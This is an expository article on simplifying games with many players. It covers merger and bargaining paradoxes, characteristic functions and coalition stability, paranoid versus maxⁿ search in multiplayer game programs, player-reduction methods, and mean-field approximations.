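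If two of the firms merge, only two players remain. Now R = q, so each produces ⅓ at a margin of ⅓ and earns 1/9, or about 0.111. The merging firms used to earn 2/16 = 0.125 between them, so their joint profit falls by 11%. The outsider's profit rises by 78%, from 0.0625 to 0.111.

The merged firm cuts output to raise the price. If the outsider kept producing ¼, the merged firm would produce ⅜ and earn 0.141, more than before. But the higher price leads the outsider to produce more, which takes away the gain. The merged firm cannot avoid this by promising to keep its output at ½, because it would then gain by breaking the promise. In this model, the merged firm is no different from its remaining rival, so the merger has the same effect on the market as closing one of the two merging firms.

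With more firms, a merger is profitable only if it includes nearly all of them. If M of N equal firms merge, their joint profit changes from M/(N + 1)² to 1/(N − M + 2)². With ten firms, a merger of eight lowers their joint profit, while a merger of nine raises it by about half.

This kind of loss also occurs outside markets. *Losses Due to Merger* (Cave, 1980) gives a game in which two players decide whether to cooperate with each other while an outsider decides whether to be mild or harsh. If the outsider is mild, the two players face a prisoner's dilemma. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. The outsider does better by being harsh only when both players cooperate, and they then earn 0.

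When the two players act separately, neither cooperates, the outsider stays mild, and the pair earns 4 in total. If they are merged into one player, that player does better by cooperating whatever the outsider does, so the outsider turns harsh and the pair earns 0. The pair was better off when its members could not trust each other, because the outsider had no reason to act against them.

### When merging firms gain

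A common reply to the Cournot result is that mergers can cut costs. In the three-firm example, suppose the merged firm saves s on each unit. It then produces (1 + 2s)/3 and earns the square of that amount, which exceeds the two firms' combined profit before the merger, 0.125, if s is above about 0.03. The margin before the merger was ¼, so a saving of just over 12% of that margin makes the merger profitable.

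Even a larger cost saving may not make a merger profitable when the firms are different. The University of Toronto's *Merger simulation with linear Cournot model* gives an example with four firms, in which two firms with unit costs of 100 and 125 merge. The merged firm produces all its output at a unit cost of 97, but its profit is 25,764.5, less than the 27,194 the two firms earned together before the merger. The price rises from 194 to 210.5, and both of the other firms earn more.

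Another reply is that many firms choose prices, not quantities. In 1985, the economists Raymond Deneckere and Carl Davidson showed that mergers benefit the merging firms in a model where firms set prices for similar but not identical products. When the merged firm raises its prices, its rivals raise theirs too, which helps the merged firm.

For example, suppose three firms have no costs and each sells 1 − 2p + ½r units, where p is its own price and r is the sum of its rivals' prices. Each firm charges ⅓ and earns 0.222. If two merge, they raise their prices to about 0.391 and the outsider charges about 0.348. The table compares the resulting profits with those in the Cournot example.

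| How firms compete | Merging pair, before | Merging pair, after | Outsider, before | Outsider, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities, no cost saving | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.063 | 0.111 |
| Quantities, saving of 0.1 per unit | 0.125 | 0.160 | 0.063 | 0.090 |
| Prices, no cost saving | 0.444 | 0.459 | 0.222 | 0.242 |

The merger is now profitable, but it raises the outsider's profit by 9% and the merging pair's by only 3%, so each firm would still prefer to let the other two merge. *An Aggregative Games Approach to Merger Analysis in Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly* (Nocke, 2025) extends the analysis of price competition to firms that sell several products and differ from one another in any way.

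Firms can also decline a merger that would lose money. Salant and colleagues attribute the results they call "bizarre" to treating market structure as given. Cave found similar losses under most of the other standard ways of solving a game, and concluded that the analyst should explain which firms would merge instead of assuming it.

### Bargaining as a group

Joining forces can also weaken people in a negotiation. Suppose three people can share $1 if they all agree on how to divide it, and get nothing otherwise. A standard prediction, the Nash bargaining solution, is the division that maximizes the product of their gains from agreeing. Here, each person gets a third. If two of them bargain as one, the pair gets half and the outsider gets half. The pair then splits its half equally, so each member gets a quarter. The economist John Harsanyi described this joint-bargaining paradox in 1977.

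Cave proved that the same thing happens to any group of two or more that leaves somebody out, as long as the amount to be shared is fixed and everybody must agree. A group of c out of n people receives c/n if its members bargain separately and 1/(n − c + 1) if they bargain as one. If nine out of ten people bargain as one, their combined share falls from 90% to 50%.

Chae and Heidhues, who model a coalition as a player with its members' combined preferences, attribute the Harsanyi paradox to the members giving up their separate rights to talk. When two people bargaining with one outsider form a coalition, they go from having two of three voices to one of two. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, formalizes this with a model in which randomly chosen people make proposals and the others accept or reject them. If a coalition's chance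 of making the proposal is proportional to its size, its members keep their rights. The published version (Vidal-Puga, 2012) shows that coalition sizes then act as weights in the division, so a pair sharing $1 with one outsider gets two-thirds of it, the same as if its members had bargained separately.

The paradox also requires that the pair earn nothing without the outsider. Suppose any two of the three people can earn 1 together, and all three can earn V. Another standard solution, the Shapley value, pays each person their average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join. Two people receive a total of 2V/3 if they bargain separately. If they merge into one player, they receive (1 + V)/2, the average of the 1 they earn without the outsider and the V they add by joining the outsider. Merging therefore raises their total only if V is less than 3. Their total rises from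 1.33 to 1.5 if V is 2, but falls from 2.67 to 2.5 if V is 4, because most of the gains then require the outsider.

Vidal-Puga gives an example where this balance is close. Two people who distrust each other's information can earn only 2 as a pair, instead of 2.5. Each expects 1.135 when bargaining separately, 1.125 in a coalition with a single voice, and 1.167 in a coalition that keeps both voices. With full information, both gain from forming a coalition, whether it has one voice or two.

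In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues give another case in which joining forces can help. Two cable operators in separate markets each negotiate with a broadcaster, and merging can strengthen their position. The operators bargain over separate sums, so the merger doesn't remove a claimant from a common negotiation.

An analyst can also account for a group's power without replacing its members with a single bargainer. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) keeps every individual in the calculation and uses what a coalition could get on its own as a lower limit on its share. Suppose two of the three people dividing $1 could get $0.80 without the third. An equal division would give the two only $0.67 together, so the solution raises their shares to $0.40 each and leaves $0.20 for the third person. If the two could get only $0.50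 on their own, the limit would have no effect and the division would stay equal. When several coalitions compete, as in a market with cartels, Vohra and Ray model each as acting independently and dividing its gains by this rule, then examine which coalitions could last.

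## Assuming that everyone else is one opposing side

Another way to reduce a game to two camps is to take one player or coalition and treat everyone else as a single hostile opponent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built their 1944 theory of games with three or more players on this assumption. They gave each coalition S a number, v(S), the average total payoff its members can secure if all the other players unite to keep that total as low as possible. The function v, called the characteristic function, replaces the whole game with one number per coalition.

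Luce and Raiffa explain in *A Survey of the Theory of Games* (1954) that the players outside a coalition S can harm it most by uniting, because together they can do everything they could do alone or in small groups, and more. S can therefore count on at least v(S) however the others behave.

### What each coalition can secure

In the odd-one-out game, B and C can secure an average of at most 1 against A, which they do by both copying a shared coin. The rules treat all three players alike, so v = 1 for every pair and v = −1 for every single player.

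| Coalition | v |
|---|---|
| one player | −1 |
| any pair | 1 |
| all three | 0 |

Many other games lead to the same table. Suppose A, B and C can secure −1, −2 and −3 on their own in a zero-sum game. Each pair can then secure what the third player loses, so B and C have a value of 1 together, A and C have 2, and A and B have 3. If the players halve all the stakes and A pays C ½ before the game starts, each player alone has a value of −1 and each pair has 1. Neither change affects how anyone should play. Luce and Raiffa report that a change of units and some fixed payments will turn any three-player zero-sum game into this one, as long as players can gain by forming coalitions.

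When two separate coalitions join, they can secure at least as much as the sum of what they could secure apart, because they can carry on as before. This property is called superadditivity. The Cournot merger lost money because the outsider responded by producing more, but such a response can't make a merger lower v, since v is already calculated as if the outsiders do their worst.

For ten players with ten strategies each, a payoff table holds 100 billion numbers, while the characteristic function v has only 1,023 values, one for each coalition. Calculating v is still hard, because the ten players can split into two camps in 511 ways, and each split is a two-player zero-sum game. When five players face five, each side has 100,000 strategies. Luce and Raiffa call such calculations "generally overwhelming" and hope that social scientists will find ways to estimate v by studying real groups.

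### Who joins whom, and who gets what

In the odd-one-out game, v shows that any two players gain by uniting against the third. It doesn't show which two will unite or how they will share their winnings. Suppose A and B agree to split them equally, so that each gets ½ and C loses 1. C can tempt B away by offering ¾ and keeping ¼. But A, who would now lose 1, can offer C an equal split, and then B would lose 1 instead.

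No agreement in this game is safe from such offers. A division of the payoffs is in the core if no coalition could secure more for its members by breaking away. Here, a division in the core would have to give each pair at least 1. Adding the three conditions counts every player twice, so the three players would need a total of at least 1½. Their payoffs always add up to 0, so the core is empty.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed a weaker kind of stability, which applies to a set of divisions. One division dominates another if every member of some coalition prefers the first and the coalition can secure its share of it. A set is a solution if no division in the set dominates another in the set, and every division outside the set is dominated by one inside. The three equal splits, in which two players get ½ each and the third loses 1, form a solution. In any other division, at least two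 players get less than ½, and both would gain by uniting and splitting 1 equally. Moving from one equal split to another benefits only one player, so no pair would agree to it.

But the game has infinitely many other solutions. In one of them, C always loses 0.2 while A and B divide that 0.2 in every possible way. There is a solution like this for every fixed payoff to C from −1 up to, but not including, ½. Together, the solutions include every division in which nobody loses more than 1, so the theory rules out none of these divisions. Luce and Raiffa quote McKinsey, who called this an "embarrassing richness of solutions" in *Introduction to the Theory of Games* (1952).

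Luce and Raiffa also object that a solution does not specify which coalitions will form, although this is probably the easiest thing to observe in a real conflict. In *On Coalition Formation*, Shenoy notes that most later research did not predict this either, and presents two models that do. In the first, an outcome is stable if no coalition could form and give all its members more. Suppose any two of three players can earn 2 together, all three can earn 2.5 together, and a player alone earns nothing. No outcome is stable, because adding up the payoffs of the three possible pairs counts each player twice and gives at most 5. At least one pair must therefore be getting less than 2, and both its members could get more by forming their own coalition.

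In Shenoy's second model, a coalition leaves only if it would gain no matter how the existing coalitions had shared their earnings. This model predicts that all three players will stay together, because for any pair, some divisions of the 2.5 give that pair more than 2. The two models use the same characteristic function, so their different predictions come entirely from their assumptions about how coalitions break up.

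### Threats that would hurt the outsiders

To calculate v, an analyst assumes that outsiders will do as much damage as they can, no matter how much they lose themselves. Luce and Raiffa discuss an example from McKinsey in which player 1 has no choice and player 2 chooses between two outcomes.

| Player 2's choice | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| first option | 0 | −1,000 |
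| second option | 10 | 0 |

Player 1 can be sure of only 0, because player 2 could pick the first option. Player 2 can also guarantee 0 by picking the second. Together they can get 10. The characteristic function therefore treats the two players as equals, and the Shapley value, which is a player's average contribution, is 5 for each. But player 2 would lose 1,000 by holding player 1 to 0 and would probably choose the second option anyway, so player 1 has good reason to refuse to share the 10.

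The same problem arises in the Cournot example with three equal firms. When two of them merge, the pair and the outsider each earn 0.111. But the outsider could produce enough to lower the price to the cost of production, and the pair would then earn nothing. The characteristic function therefore gives the pair a value of 0, even though the outsider would give up its own profit of 0.111 by producing that much.

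Other ways of calculating a coalition's value take into account the harm a threat does to the player who carries it out. *Values for Strategic Games in Which Players Cooperate* (Carpente, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2003) mentions several that use Nash equilibrium instead of the worst case. In McKinsey's example, player 2 picks the second option in equilibrium, so player 1 is worth 10 alone and gains nothing from an agreement. But a game may have several equilibria, and an analyst would again need some way to choose among them.

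### When the outsiders do not unite

In the odd-one-out game, the three values for single players add up to −3, although the players' payoffs always add up to 0. Each value is correct as a guarantee, but all three can't occur at once, because A, B and C can't each face the other two as a united pair. If nobody unites, every player averages 0 in equilibrium.

In 1963, the mathematicians Robert Thrall and William Lucas proposed a way to describe games that avoids this problem. A partition divides all the players into coalitions, and a partition function gives each coalition a separate value for each partition it could belong to. The table compares the two approaches. The partition values come from equilibrium play between the coalitions.

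| Coalition and situation | Odd-one-out game | Three Cournot firms |
|---|---|---|
| one player, by the characteristic function | −1 | 0 |
| one player, others separate | 0 | 0.063 |
| one player, others united | −1 | 0.111 |
| a pair, by the characteristic function | 1 | 0 |
| a pair, facing the third player | 1 | 0.111 |
| all three together | 0 | 0.25 |

An outsider is worse off when the others unite in the odd-one-out game but better off when the other firms merge in the Cournot model. The characteristic function can't represent this difference because it assigns a single player only one value, whether or not the others join together.

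The difference matters when an analyst asks whether all three firms would stay merged. The characteristic function assigns zero to a firm or pair that leaves, because it could not be sure of earning anything. The three firms could then divide their profit of 0.25 in any way, and none would have a reason to leave. But if the other two stayed together, a firm that left would earn 0.111. Paying all three that much to stay would take 0.333, more than they earn. If the other two split up, a firm that left would earn only 0.063, so an equal share of 0.083 would be enough to keep it. The analyst therefore has to predict how the remaining firms would respond.

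Partition functions also need many more numbers.

| Players | Coalitions | Partitions | Values in a partition function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 31 | 52 | 151 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 562,595 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 5 × 10¹³ | about 4 × 10¹⁴ |

Even a game with three players and two strategies each has a partition function of ten values, and with 20 players nobody could examine every value separately. An analyst who wants to avoid the characteristic function's pessimistic assumption therefore needs another simplification, such as ruling out most possible coalitions in advance.

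### A guarantee instead of a forecast

One can reply to these criticisms that v is meant to measure how much a coalition can secure for its members, however foolishly or spitefully the outsiders act, and not to predict what it will earn. A coalition might want this number when deciding whether it can afford a fixed payment. In a zero-sum game, the outsiders as a group gain whatever the coalition loses, so they lose nothing by doing their worst. McKinsey's objection therefore applies only when the interests of the two sides are not fully opposed.

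Luce and Raiffa accept a version of this defence. They think assuming that outsiders will unite can make sense in a theory of what rational players should do, but not in one meant to describe real conflicts. If the outsiders don't unite, the coalition may get more than v, and working out how much more would require a theory of how people behave.

The amount that players can guarantee themselves can depend on whether they are able to choose at random. Carpente and colleagues propose a version of v for situations where random choice is not plausible. In the odd-one-out game, a player who must pick a fixed face can guarantee only a loss of no more than 2, and a pair that must pick two fixed faces can guarantee only 0. The values of a pair and its opponent then no longer add up to 0.

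The meaning of a guarantee is also less clear when members of a coalition can't share their winnings. Suppose A and B jointly choose left or right, and C separately chooses left or right. If everyone goes left, B pays A 1. If everyone goes right, A pays B 1. Otherwise nobody pays. A and B want neither of them to lose on average, but no plan guarantees this. If there is any chance that they go left, B loses on average when C goes left, and if there is any chance that they go right, A loses on average when C goes right.

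But if A and B knew how often C goes left, they could go right equally often, and their average payments would cancel out. C therefore can't prevent them from breaking even, although they can't guarantee it in advance. In *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, Aumann (1961) distinguishes what a coalition can guarantee from what its opponents can't prevent, and shows that the two lead to different characteristic functions. When members can compensate each other, the two are the same because of the minimax theorem.

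### Programs that expect everyone to attack them

Programs for board games with three or more players can use the same assumption. Such a program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it looks a few turns ahead and uses an evaluation function to estimate each player's prospects in the resulting positions. It also needs an assumption about how the other players will choose their moves.

Suppose A can make a safe move, which earns 4 whatever happens next, or a bold one. After the bold move, B and then C can either attack A or leave A alone, with these payoffs:

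| After the bold move | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither attacks | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| only B attacks | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| only C attacks | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| both attack | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The standard method, maxⁿ, assumes that each player maximises their own payoff. C does better by not attacking, whatever B has done. B expects this and would get 5 for leaving A alone but only 3 for attacking, so B doesn't attack either. A can therefore expect 8 and makes the bold move.

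In paranoid search, A assumes that B and C ignore their own payoffs and try to minimise A's. A expects them both to attack if it makes the bold move, which would leave it with 1, so it makes the safe move and gets 4. If B and C really care about their own payoffs, this is half of what A would have got from the bold move.

Best-reply search is a compromise in which only the opponent who can hurt A most moves between two of A's turns, and the others skip theirs. In this example, skipping a turn is the same as leaving A alone. B's attack would reduce A's payoff to 5 and C's would reduce it to 6, so the program values the bold move at 5 and chooses it. In many games, skipping turns creates positions that the rules do not allow. A later version called BRS+ avoids this by giving each of the other opponents a plausible move, chosen by a quick rule.

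The maxⁿ method has trouble with ties. If B also earned 5 when attacking alone, B would have no reason to prefer either choice, and A's payoff could be 8 or 5. This is the kingmaking problem again, and a program has to break the tie with an arbitrary rule or a guess about B.

### Why pessimism lets a program look further ahead

Treating the opponents as one enemy turns the game into a two-player zero-sum game, so the program can use alpha-beta search to skip moves that can't affect its decision. Suppose the program in the example has already found that the safe move earns 4. If the first continuation it checks after the bold move has both opponents attacking, it can reject the bold move without checking the others. A maxⁿ program can't do this, because it has to compare B's and C's payoffs to find out whether they would attack.

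The savings are much larger in a real game. With three players, ten moves per turn and a search six turns deep, there are a million sequences of moves, but in the best case a paranoid program has to examine only about 10,000. To confirm that a plan for A works, it checks one move at each of A's two turns and every move at the other four, or 10⁴ sequences. Showing that A's alternatives are no better takes only about a hundred more, because the program may need to check just one hostile reply to each of A's moves.

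Best-reply search also saves effort by letting only one opponent move between A's turns. With 10 moves each, B and C then have 20 possible replies instead of 10 × 10 = 100 combinations. A also moves every second turn of the search instead of every third, so the search covers more of A's future moves. The deeper search can make up for a wrong assumption about the opponents if it reveals something important.

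### How well pessimistic programs play

*Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) compared these methods on eight board games with no hidden information. In each match, the method under test controlled one player and standard maxⁿ programs controlled the others. Each method played from every seat, with each of 30 evaluation functions learned by self-play, against each of 30 groups of opponents. This made 2,700 matches per method for each three-player game and 3,600 for each four-player game. All programs had ten seconds per move.

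A win counted as 100, a draw as 0 and a loss as −100. A player with several equal opponents loses more often than it wins, so a negative score doesn't mean a method is weak. The scores of maxⁿ against other maxⁿ programs show what a player would achieve against equal opponents.

| Game | Paranoid | BRS+ | Maxⁿ | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blokus | −37 | −42 | −47 | −45 |
| Threehex | −24 | −24 | −32 | −24 |
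| Quadamazons | −39 | −37 | −45 | −40 |
| Separated Teamhex | −9 | −12 | −13 | −10 |
| Three-player Hex | −1 | −1 | −4 | +1 |
| Hey, That's My Fish! | −25 | −15 | −28 | +6 |
| Triinversion (three-player Othello) | −36 | −29 | −33 | +5 |
| Quadrothello (four-player Othello) | −81 | −81 | −48 | −12 |
| **Average reported** | **−33.5** | **−32.6** | **−32.7** | **−16.5** |

The first three methods score almost the same on average, but their scores differ widely between games. Paranoid search was the best method in Blokus, where players compete for space on a shared board. In Quadrothello it scored −81, which means it won only about one match in ten if there were no draws, while maxⁿ won about one in four. That one game accounts for paranoid search's poor average. Across the other seven games, weighted equally, it averages about −24 and maxⁿ about −29.

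The original best-reply search could play only five of the games, because the other games would have needed new code to handle the illegal positions it creates. It averaged −39 on those five, compared with −32 for BRS+ and −27 for maxⁿ.

The new method, a version of maxⁿ, repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best instead of looking a fixed number of turns ahead. It then makes the move it selected most often during the search. It was the best method, or tied for best, in every game except Blokus. This suggests that a program can look further ahead in promising lines without assuming that its opponents have united. For Blokus, Cohen-Solal proposes combining the same kind of search with the paranoid assumption, but has not yet tested this.

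The opponents in these matches were never allied, since each maxⁿ program tried to maximise its own result. Paranoid search therefore succeeded in some games even though its assumption was false, probably because it could search more deeply. When Cohen-Solal cut the time per move to one second, maxⁿ did better on average than both paranoid search and BRS+. Cohen-Solal argues that skipping moves saves less in a short search, so the extra depth no longer makes up for the wrong assumption. The experiment did not test how well paranoid search protects a player from a real alliance.

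Earlier comparisons were also mixed. *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2021) cites work in which paranoid search beat maxⁿ at four-player chess. In three-player Chinese checkers, the maxⁿ assumption worked better than the paranoid one when researchers built each into Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by playing out many continuations. Other researchers found that paranoid and best-reply search beat Monte Carlo tree search in several games with little computing time. That result doesn't contradict Cohen-Solal's one-second test, because the rival there was maxⁿ.

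Part of the explanation may be how much players can affect each other. Goodman and colleagues describe a range from "highly adversarial" games to "multiplayer solitaire", in which players mostly pursue their own scores. At the solitaire end, a paranoid program would waste effort preparing for attacks that rarely happen. Adding players does not always move a game along this range. In their study of eight modern tabletop games with two to four players, the number of players had no general effect on the games' characteristics, although some games changed considerably.

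### When pessimism pays

Whether a player should prepare for the worst depends on how likely it is and how much the player gives up by preparing. In the small example with the bold and safe moves, suppose B and C both attack with probability p and otherwise both leave A alone. The bold move then earns A an average of 8 − 7p, which is more than the safe move's 4 if p is below 4/7, or about 57%. B and C would each lose 3 by attacking together, so A should probably make the bold move unless there is some sign that they would accept that loss.

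In the odd-one-out game, B and C have a good reason to unite, so A may want to limit the loss by tossing a coin. If B and C are instead tossing separate coins, this precaution does A no harm, since A averages 0 with either face. But if they both show heads out of habit, A loses an average of 1 by tossing a coin and would lose nothing by showing heads too.

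## Replacing many players by a few or by an average

A large market may have hundreds of similar traders, with no obvious way to divide them into two sides. Analysts can use a few players to represent them all, a method called player reduction, or have each trader respond to the average behaviour of the rest. Both approaches work best in symmetric games, where the players are interchangeable.

### Moving players in blocks

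Treating players as interchangeable makes the payoff table much smaller, but filling it in can still take too long if every entry requires a simulation. Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2005) describe this problem in *Approximate strategic reasoning through hierarchical reduction of large symmetric games*. They were preparing a program for a tournament in which eight automated travel agents at a time bought flights, hotel rooms and entertainment. They wanted to compare 35 strategies, which gave 118 million combinations, and each took about two hours to estimate reliably.

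They proposed hierarchical reduction, in which each player of a smaller game controls a block of players in the full game. Grouping eight players into four blocks of two left 73,815 combinations, and two blocks of four left 630. The method relies on payoffs changing smoothly with the number of players using each strategy. If payoffs are nearly the same whether five or six players use a strategy, an analyst using blocks of two loses little by considering only even numbers.

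Grouping players into blocks works fairly well for a sealed-bid auction with four bidders. Each bidder's value for the item is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In equilibrium, everyone bids ¾ of their value. An analyst who left out two of the bidders would predict ½. With two blocks of two, where each block picks one fraction for both its members, the prediction is ⅔. If all four bidders used ⅔, the most that one of them could gain by changing their bidding would be nearly ten times smaller than if all four used ½.

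In other games, blocks can reverse the prediction. Suppose twelve people each decide whether to pay 1 into a fund, and every payment gives each of the twelve 0.25. A person who pays gets back only 0.25 of that 1, and so loses 0.75 whatever the others do. So nobody pays, although each person would gain 2 if everybody paid.

If the game is reduced to two blocks of six, each member of a block that pays contributes 1 and gets 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 from the block's payments, a gain of 0.5. The gain is the same whatever the other block does, so the reduced game predicts that everybody pays.

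| Number of blocks | People per block | Each member's gain when the block pays | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | +0.50 | everybody pays |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | no clear prediction |
| 4 | 3 | −0.25 | nobody pays |
| 6 | 2 | −0.50 | nobody pays |
| 12 (the full game) | 1 | −0.75 | nobody pays |

The prediction for two blocks would be right if each group of six could sign a binding agreement, but it is wrong for people who decide separately, because the reduced game leaves out the case where only one person changes their choice.

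### Letting one player move alone

Twins reduction, which Ficici, Parkes and Pfeffer introduced in 2008, is designed to examine that. It reduces the game to two players, each of whom acts as one person and treats the other as everybody else. In the fund example, a player who expects the other eleven to pay gets 2 by paying and 2.75 by not paying. If the player expects them not to pay, the payoffs are −0.75 and 0. Not paying is better by 0.75 either way, as in the full game.

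A reduced game with only two players is severely limited, because it never includes a situation in which people use three different strategies. It also treats everyone else as moving together. In the odd-one-out game, for example, it assumes that B's and C's coins always match, which in effect makes them a team against A. The reduced game has the same three equilibria as the original, but it gives the wrong payoff for the one in which everyone tosses a coin. A player in the reduced game differs from the other two half the time and loses 2, for an average of −1, while the true average is 0.

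Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012) combined the two ideas in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*. In deviation-preserving reduction, each player in the smaller game acts as one person, and the other players together represent everyone else. If 25 traders become five players, each player acts as one trader and treats the other four as six traders each.

Suppose two of the five players choose strategy 1, one chooses strategy 2 and two choose strategy 3. Hierarchical reduction simulates a market with 10, 5 and 10 traders using strategies 1, 2 and 3. In deviation-preserving reduction, a player who chose strategy 1 has one other player using it, so the simulation has 1 + 6 = 7 traders on strategy 1, 6 on strategy 2 and 12 on strategy 3. The player who chose strategy 2 needs a different simulation, with 12, 1 and 12 traders.

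The method therefore needs more simulations than hierarchical reduction, but far fewer than the full game. According to Wright, the full game for the simulated stock market with 25 traders, assuming ten strategies, has 52,451,256 combinations. The deviation-preserving version needs 7,150, and hierarchical reduction to five players would need 2,002. At one second per combination, the deviation-preserving version would take about two hours of computing, compared with 20 months for the full game.

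Everyone choosing the same pure strategy is an equilibrium of the full game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the deviation-preserving game. To check such an equilibrium, an analyst needs only the payoffs when one person switches, and the reduced game takes these directly from the full game.

Mixed equilibria have no such guarantee. Suppose every trader chooses between strategies A and B by tossing a coin. In the full game, the chance that all 24 of a trader's rivals choose A is about one in 17 million. In the reduced game, four coin tosses determine what all 24 rivals do, so the chance is one in 16. If payoffs are unusual when nearly everyone uses the same strategy, the reduced game gives those cases far too much weight and may have an equilibrium that the full game lacks.

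### How accurate reduced games are

Wiedenbeck and Wellman tested these methods on games small enough to analyse in full, with 12 players and six strategies. They used 250 congestion games, 250 local-effect games and 250 credit networks. In local-effect games, a strategy's payoff depends on how many players choose it or certain related strategies. In credit networks, players decide how much credit to give one another, at the risk that borrowers will default.

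The table shows the average distance between the reduced game's equilibrium probabilities and the full game's. Identical strategies have a distance of 0, and two different pure strategies have a distance of about 1.41.

| Kind of game | Reduction | 2 players | 4 players | 6 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | hierarchical | 0.435 | 0.117 | 0.099 |
| Congestion | deviation-preserving | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
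| Local-effect | hierarchical | 0.503 | 0.117 | 0.088 |
| Local-effect | deviation-preserving | 0.128 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Credit network | hierarchical | 0.713 | 0.860 | 0.467 |
| Credit network | deviation-preserving | 0.703 | 0.640 | 0.564 |

In the first two kinds of game, deviation-preserving reduction to two players (the same as twins reduction) came about as close as hierarchical reduction to four or six players. Neither method came close in the credit networks, where hierarchical reduction did better with six players. But the researchers computed only one equilibrium per game, so some of the distance may come from comparing two different equilibria.

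They also measured how much one player could gain in the full game by deviating from the reduced game's equilibrium. On this test, deviation-preserving reduction did better in all three kinds of game with a similar number of simulations, though a few of the differences could have been due to chance.

These tests cannot show how the methods perform on games too large to solve, which are the ones that need reducing. In their survey of simulation-based analysis, Wellman and colleagues warn that the error can be arbitrarily large in the worst case. An analyst can still test whether a proposed equilibrium holds in the full game by simulating that game with one player deviating, which is manageable if the equilibrium uses only a few strategies. They cite a 2018 study in which Brinkman reduced financial markets with up to 216 traders to games with four or six players. The checks showed that traders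 could gain little by deviating, compared with the ordinary variation in the simulated results. However, such checks cannot find equilibria that the reduced game missed.

Newer methods often make reduction unnecessary. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's compact tables can hold some games with a hundred or more players. When simulations are too slow to fill such a table, a neural network can estimate the missing payoffs. In *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019) trained a network on a tiny fraction of a game's outcomes to predict what a player would earn by switching strategy.

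### Responding to the average

With enough players, an analyst can stop tracking individuals. In a mean-field game, each player responds to the distribution of everyone else's choices and assumes that their own choice has no effect on it. Lasry and Lions, and separately Huang, Malhamé and Caines, developed the theory in the 2000s.

*On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026) defines an equilibrium by two conditions. A player's strategy must be a best reply to the population distribution, and that distribution must be the one that results when everybody uses that strategy. The second, a consistency condition, replaces the task of finding a separate strategy for each of n players.

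*Large Games* (Gradwohl and Kalai, 2021) gives an example in which people decide whether to stay at home during a pandemic. Suppose staying at home is worth 0.4 and going out is worth 1 − p, where p is the share of other people who go out. If people expected p to be below 0.6, they would all go out, and p would be 1. If they expected it to be above 0.6, they would all stay at home, and p would be 0. Their expectation can be correct only if p = 0.6, because both choices are then worth 0.4 and people are willing to split in that proportion. The calculation is the same for a thousand people or a million.

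In most mean-field games, players make decisions over time, so the analyst has to find how the distribution changes. The analyst still has to solve only one typical player's problem. *Mean Field Games for Renewable Energy Development* (2026), for instance, applies the approach to energy producers.

### How fast the error shrinks

Real populations are finite, so the actual distribution varies by chance. If 100 other people each go out with probability 0.6, the share who do so typically differs from 60% by about 5 percentage points (one standard deviation). With 10,000 people, it differs by about 0.5 points. In the example, the payoff from going out falls in a straight line as attendance rises, so the effects of turnouts above and below 60% cancel out on average. If crowding became much worse above 60%, they would not cancel, and a person could gain a little by staying at home more often.

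Researchers can usually prove that a mean-field equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the real game, with an error ε proportional to 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many players. The proofs typically assume that the players are alike, that only the distribution of their choices or situations matters, and that a small change in this distribution changes payoffs and later events by at most a proportional amount.

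The 2026 energy paper proves the same rate for its producers, and *Infinite-Dimensional LQ Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2026) proves it for a class of games in which random shocks hit all players at once. The second proof needs a contraction condition, under which each round of recalculating the players' responses brings any two candidate answers closer together. Most earlier results limit only the average gain from deviating, so a few players in unusual situations might still gain a lot. Djete and Touzi prove limits that apply to every player or, under weaker assumptions, to every player whose starting situation is not too extreme.

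The constant in front of 1/√n can be very large. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error that is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is how much players value a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100, and bringing it back down takes 10,000 times as many players.

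Small chance differences can also grow over time. Suppose a population of 10,000 should split evenly between two places, but every round doubles any imbalance. Chance alone typically creates an imbalance of 0.5 percentage points, which grows to 32 points after six rounds. With a population a hundred times larger, reaching that imbalance takes only three or four more rounds. In *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) proved that in some games the number of players needed for a good approximation doubles with every extra round, so a 30-round game might need about a billion players.

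### Large players, hubs and several equilibria

The mean-field approach assumes that no individual matters much, and this assumption fails if one bank or firm dominates a market. Analysts can model such a player separately and average only the small ones. *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games* (2025) does this for games in which many small players respond to a leader. Its general bound on the error from averaging shrinks more slowly than 1/√n as the number of players, n, grows.

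In a network, one person can be influential even if the population is huge. Suppose the people in the pandemic example care only about the share of their own neighbours who go out. Someone with ten neighbours can lose 0.1 because of one neighbour's decision, whether the population is a thousand or a million. If everyone's only neighbour is the same well-connected person, that person's decision changes everyone else's payoff from going out by 1. Gradwohl and Kalai point out that the usual results for large games can still apply to a network if every player has many neighbours.

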